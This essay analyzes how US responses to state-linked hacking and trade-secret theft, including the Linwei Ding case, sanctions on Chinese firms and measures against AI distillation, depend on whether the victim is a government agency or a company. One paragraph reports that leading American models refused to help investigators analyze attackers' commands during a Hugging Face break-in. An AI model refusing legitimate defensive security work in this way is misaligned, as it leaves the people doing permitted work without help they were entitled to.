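On January 17, 2025, the US Treasury Department imposed sanctions over Chinese intrusions against both a government department and companies (Willkie, *OFAC sanctions PRC-based actors for compromising networks of government and private entities*, 2025). It sanctioned Yin Kecheng, a hacker in Shanghai, for allegedly helping to break into the Treasury's own office network, and said Yin was affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security. It also sanctioned a cybersecurity company in Sichuan over intrusions by Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that had broken into several American telephone and internet companies.

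The two cases are the closest thing in the public record to a controlled comparison. They involved the same accused country, American administration and kind of penalty, and the purpose of both was apparently to gather intelligence. The clearest difference was who owned the networks, and the response hardly differed. In the Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Company Associated with Salt Typhoon*, Deputy Secretary Adewale Adeyemo promised to hold accountable hackers who target "the American people, our companies, and the United States government", but singled out those who had targeted the Treasury itself.

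The comparison has flaws. The administration had three days left in office, so its successor would face most of the diplomatic consequences. The Treasury may have been unusually keen to punish a burglary of its own offices. The telephone companies also carry officials' calls, which makes them closer to a government target than a steel company is. But an AI laboratory whose models run on classified networks is ambiguous in the same way, so the telephone companies are a good precedent in this respect.

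The day before the sanctions, Biden had also broadened the 2015 order to cover break-ins at government or private networks that threatened national security, even without a commercial motive. A future president could use the same power after the theft of a nationalized laboratory's model. The American government was therefore more able and more willing to punish spying on its agencies in 2025 than when it lost the personnel records.

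### When China is the victim

Clapper thought that countries that spy should not condemn others for doing the same. Chinese officials have readily condemned American spying on Chinese state institutions, even though their own hackers are among the most active in the world.

In September 2022 Chinese investigators accused the NSA of stealing data from Northwestern Polytechnical University, a state university in Xi'an that does military research. The Foreign Ministry formally protested to the American embassy. In April 2025 police in Harbin issued wanted notices for three people they described as NSA agents, over alleged attacks on the Asian Winter Games and on infrastructure in the surrounding province. That October the Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of breaking into the National Time Service Center, which keeps the country's official time.

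Outside an army, few intelligence targets are more conventional than a university with military contracts. If states really accepted spying on such places, China would have had little reason to protest in public. It may have wanted mainly to answer American accusations with its own, and its wanted notices look like copies of American indictments. The protests led to no serious penalty that is publicly known. Still, they show that a state can denounce spying on its own institutions while spying on others, and it doesn't seem to lose much by being inconsistent.

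The United States could do the same after nationalization. American officials would have to abandon the reticence they showed in 2015, and they would sound less convincing to governments that remembered it. But that reticence was one administration's choice, and other governments have never treated it as a requirement of espionage.

### Charges without a trial

When the United States charged five Chinese officers in 2014, the immediate effects partly harmed the United States itself, because China suspended its participation in a working group on cybersecurity that the two governments had set up the year before. None of the officers has stood trial. The Obama administration prepared sanctions in the summer of 2015 but never imposed them, because Xi made his promise first.

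The harshest measures in this episode were therefore a threat and arrest warrants that nobody could serve. The United States did get a promise about future conduct, but it does not seem to have asked for one about personnel records. In this case ownership, or more exactly the purpose that officials inferred from it, affected the government's demands more than its actions.

Prosecuting a foreign state's company proved almost as difficult as prosecuting the state's officers. The Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned steelmaker, was charged with economic espionage over an American chemical company's method of making white pigment. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case—With Prejudice* recounts how Pangang's companies spent years contesting whether prosecutors had properly delivered the summonses. The trial court repeatedly ruled that they had not, because handing the papers to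 an affiliate in the United States did not satisfy the rules then in force. The companies lost several other pretrial arguments over the following decade, but the Justice Department finally dropped the case and cannot bring the same charges again.

Walter Liew, the California engineer who sold DuPont's secrets to Pangang, received a 15-year sentence in 2014. The victim this time was a private company, but as with the atomic spies, the courts imprisoned the person within reach rather than the foreign state's organization.

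### The engineer who copied Google's AI secrets

In the most important American case about AI theft so far, Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer at Google, copied confidential files about the data centers where the company trains its large models. He joined Google in 2019 and began copying the files three years later, while a young Chinese technology company was recruiting him. According to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026), the files described Google's own AI chips, its networking equipment and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. The case did not involve model weights, and Ding was not proven to be a spy.

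Ding uploaded the files to a personal account between May 2022 and the spring of 2023. That year he founded a company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). At the end of 2023 he applied to a talent program sponsored by the Shanghai city government, writing that he planned to help make China's computing power internationally competitive. That December, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

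In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* described a theft "for the benefit of the People's Republic of China". Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that on August 20 the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out all seven espionage counts but left the theft counts in place.

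Chhabria had earlier read the espionage statute broadly. In an order that Courthouse News quotes, he held that prosecutors had to prove only that Ding intended or knew that his theft would benefit the Chinese government or something it controlled. They did not have to show that a foreign government had sponsored or coordinated the theft, or that Ding had given the secrets to anyone.

The evidence did not support even that. At a hearing, Chhabria called it a "real stretch" to infer such an intention from the uploads of spring 2023, according to Courthouse News. Ding applied to the Shanghai program months later. The ruling, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government or that he meant to give it any secrets. It found only that by late 2023 he had "developed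 an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

So under this statute, a thief can accept a government's money without intending to help it. Two defense lawyers, Adams and Brown (2026), conclude in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* that timing and even a defendant's ineptitude can undermine proof of intent. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes a description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". A competent agent with a plan and a handler would have had less room for this defense if investigators had found the handler.

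The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* summed up the ruling as "the government proved a theft and did not prove a state". It also called the timing awkward for a Justice Department that had been presenting the theft of AI secrets as a national security matter.

On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. He could have imposed up to ten years on each theft count. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, plus a fine. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives the fine as $2,500, while Business Today gives it as $25,000. The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts.

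Ding might have fared worse if the government had owned Google's laboratory. If the files had counted as national defense information, prosecutors could have charged him with gathering it. They would have had to show only that he had reason to believe the information would help a foreign nation, not that he set out to benefit a government. But the maximum for gathering is ten years, the same as for each of the theft counts that survived, and the judge, who thought the theft feeble, might not have imposed a much longer sentence.

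### Sanctions where the prosecution had failed

On October 19, 2026, the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four other Chinese entities. One was MiraclePlus, which runs a start-up program and had given Zhisuan seed money for a share of the company. The others were two venture funds in the MiraclePlus group, set up in 2020 and 2022, and a partnership that the older fund wholly owned. Americans may no longer invest in any of the five or buy significant amounts of their shares or debt.

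The department acted under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which it had used against a Russian broker in February. The act does not require a link to a foreign government. The department only had to find that Zhisuan "knowingly engaged in, or benefitted from" significant theft of Americans' trade secrets after the law took effect on January 5, 2023 (ABC News, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026). The department could therefore impose the sanctions two months after the judge rejected the proof of a state connection. The sanctions also covered an investor that no American court had tried.

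The act might not protect a laboratory that became part of a government department. Nationalizing a laboratory this way could therefore remove the penalty that was easiest to impose on anyone in China in the Ding case.

Within a day, the Chinese commerce ministry said that the sanctions severely harmed the rights of Chinese businesses and that the country's achievements in AI had "nothing to do with" stolen trade secrets. It also promised unspecified "necessary measures". On October 21 it urged the United States to revoke the sanctions and use the dialogue on AI that the two presidents had agreed to, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). A start-up and its early investors are not very important to the Chinese state, and the ministry's reply does not suggest that it felt much pressure to change its conduct.

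### Prison sentences for other thieves

Two other recent prison sentences seem to show that courts punish theft more heavily the closer its target is to the government. Jinchao Wei, a sailor on an American assault ship, sold defense information to a Chinese intelligence officer for $12,000 and received 200 months, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Navy Sailor Sentenced to More Than 16 Years*. Chenguang Gong, an engineer, took more than 3,600 files from a private company in the Los Angeles area, including technology developed for the government to detect nuclear missile launches and to protect fighter planes from heat-seeking missiles. He received 46 months, the Justice Department announced. Ding, whose victim had developed its technology for its own business, received less than 12 months.

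The three cases differ in more than ownership, so this order does not by itself show that nationalization deters. Wei was serving in the military, dealt directly with a foreign officer and was paid, and a jury convicted him of espionage. Gong pleaded guilty to a single count of trade-secret theft. The judge in Ding's case did not believe he had been helping a government.

Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, is an exception to this pattern. He tried to obtain secrets about jet engines from GE Aviation, a private company. Belgian police arrested him in 2018 after he traveled to Belgium to meet an employee, and an American court sentenced him in 2022 to 20 years, longer than Wei's sentence. Xu and Liew stole or tried to steal from companies, and both received very long sentences once prosecutors had proved a connection with the Chinese state. That connection seems to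 explain the severity of a sentence better than the victim's ownership does. If so, a spy who stole weights from a private Anthropic and was caught in the United States should already expect a long prison sentence.

### Penalties for distillation

American officials have been quicker to accuse Chinese companies of distillation than to punish them for it. *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's most powerful public model on a large scale. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, added that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". The Entity List is the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, and American suppliers need a hard-to-get license to sell to companies on it.

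By mid-October the US government had not put any of the developers on the list over distillation, according to Zhou (2026) in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*. Congress was considering bills to keep Chinese models out of federal agencies and military contracts. One bill would also cover models derived from Chinese ones, so that contractors could not evade the ban by renaming them. That month the government also ordered civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI, citing national security, and China's commerce ministry accused it of "overstretching the concept".

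Stan (2026), citing Reuters, reported in June in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that the Trump administration had delayed penalties on Chinese companies because it was wary of increasing tensions with Beijing. A committee of American agencies had approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List in 2025. Officials alleged, among other things, that DeepSeek supported the Chinese military and intelligence services. If the government hesitated to punish a company it considered a security threat, it might also hesitate to punish the theft of a government model.

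Penalties can also hurt American users. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) describes how the American company Hugging Face investigated a break-in that summer. The leading American models refused to analyze the attackers' commands because their safeguards could not distinguish the investigators from criminals, so Hugging Face used a Chinese model on its own hardware. Uren doubts that distillation explains most of the Chinese developers' success and argues against banning their models outright.

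The most effective answer so far may have come from the companies. In October Anthropic introduced defenses that, by its own account, cut the reasoning text available for distillation by 90 to 99 percent. It also banned tens of thousands of accounts and accepted some lost revenue and some disruption to honest customers. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, suggested that such defenses reduced the need for the government to act.

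The defenses seem to have had an effect. Z.AI missed the planned November release of its next flagship model, and *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said better safeguards against distillation were partly responsible. A state-owned laboratory that sold its models could use the same defenses.

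Chinese developers also face new limits on computing power. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19 requires licenses for Chinese companies to use large amounts of advanced American chips in foreign data centers. The Business Times' sources thought the rule could delay Z.AI's model until 2027, and that Moonshot could take a year or more between major releases, instead of its usual six months, if it lost all its foreign computing power. Five days after the rule took effect, the government blacklisted a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba and six other Asian companies, but it did so because it suspected them of diverting chips to China, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026).

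These measures may well hurt Chinese developers more than sanctions for distillation would. But they give a Chinese company no reason to refrain from distilling American models, because it would face the same limits on chips if it had never done so. In the earlier model of the thief's decision, a penalty that falls on a state's companies whether or not anyone steals does not belong in R.

### Whether ownership predicts the response

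The clearest pattern in these cases is that punishment depended on where the thief was. Everyone who went to prison was in the United States or Britain, or had traveled to a country that would hand them over. Officers who stayed in China or Russia were charged but never tried, sanctioned, or not punished at all. This was true whether the victim was a government or a company, and nationalization would not change it.

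The state of relations between the two countries is probably the next best guide to how a government will respond. Washington was preparing for Xi's visit when it withheld sanctions in 2015, and it held off blacklisting DeepSeek to avoid a quarrel with China. It was already in several quarrels with Russia when it imposed sanctions over the SolarWinds intrusions in April 2021. That July, the United States and its allies jointly blamed China for breaking into Microsoft's Exchange email software at tens of thousands of organizations, many of them private, but imposed no sanctions. If companies had more protection than agencies, one would expect the Exchange intrusions to have drawn the stronger response.

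Diplomatic relations do not fully explain how governments respond either. The sanctions over Google's secrets came less than a month after Trump and Xi met in Washington. But the targets were small. A government that wants both to punish theft and to continue talks can sanction a start-up and its investors and leave the major laboratories alone.

The scale of a theft does little to predict whether sanctions will follow. The personnel breach affected 22 million people and led to no sanctions, while one engineer's disorganized theft led to sanctions on five entities. The method mattered more, at least in the SolarWinds case, where officials objected to the number of networks the hackers had put at risk. The date of the theft also matters, because presidents gained the power to impose most of these sanctions only after 2015 and later broadened it.

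Ownership ranks below most of these. If SolarWinds counts as a government case, the United States imposed sanctions in two of the four government cases in the table and two of the four company cases. This tie is very weak evidence that ownership makes no difference. Suppose the United States imposed sanctions after 60 percent of thefts from companies and only 30 percent of thefts from agencies. Samples of four cases of each kind would still tie about 19 percent of the time, compared with about 28 percent if the true rate were 45 percent for both. Someone who began with even odds between these two possibilities should end up only about 59 percent confident that there is no difference.

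Even this calculation overstates the evidence, because it treats the cases as comparable and independent. Some are single thefts and others are campaigns that lasted for years. The same American administration decided the response in several of them, and the Treasury and telecommunications sanctions were one decision. Moving SolarWinds to the company side would change the count to three of five against one of three.

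The public cases are also a biased sample. A company that loses customers' data often has to disclose it, and prosecutors like to announce charges. An intelligence agency that discovers a theft can keep it secret, watch the intruder or feed the intruder false information. The agency thefts that become public are therefore probably those the government could not hide or wanted to answer openly. Governments may quietly tolerate being spied on much more often than the table suggests, which would make ownership matter more than it appears to.

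Comparing more cases would help somewhat. The Council on Foreign Relations keeps a public tracker of state-sponsored cyber operations that records the kind of victim and some of the government responses, so researchers could compare thefts from agencies and companies while allowing for the accused state and the year. They could learn more by describing the same theft to officials in several countries and changing only the owner of the stolen model. The officials' answers might not match what they would do in a crisis, but they would bear directly on whether allies would help the United States after a theft from a laboratory it owned.
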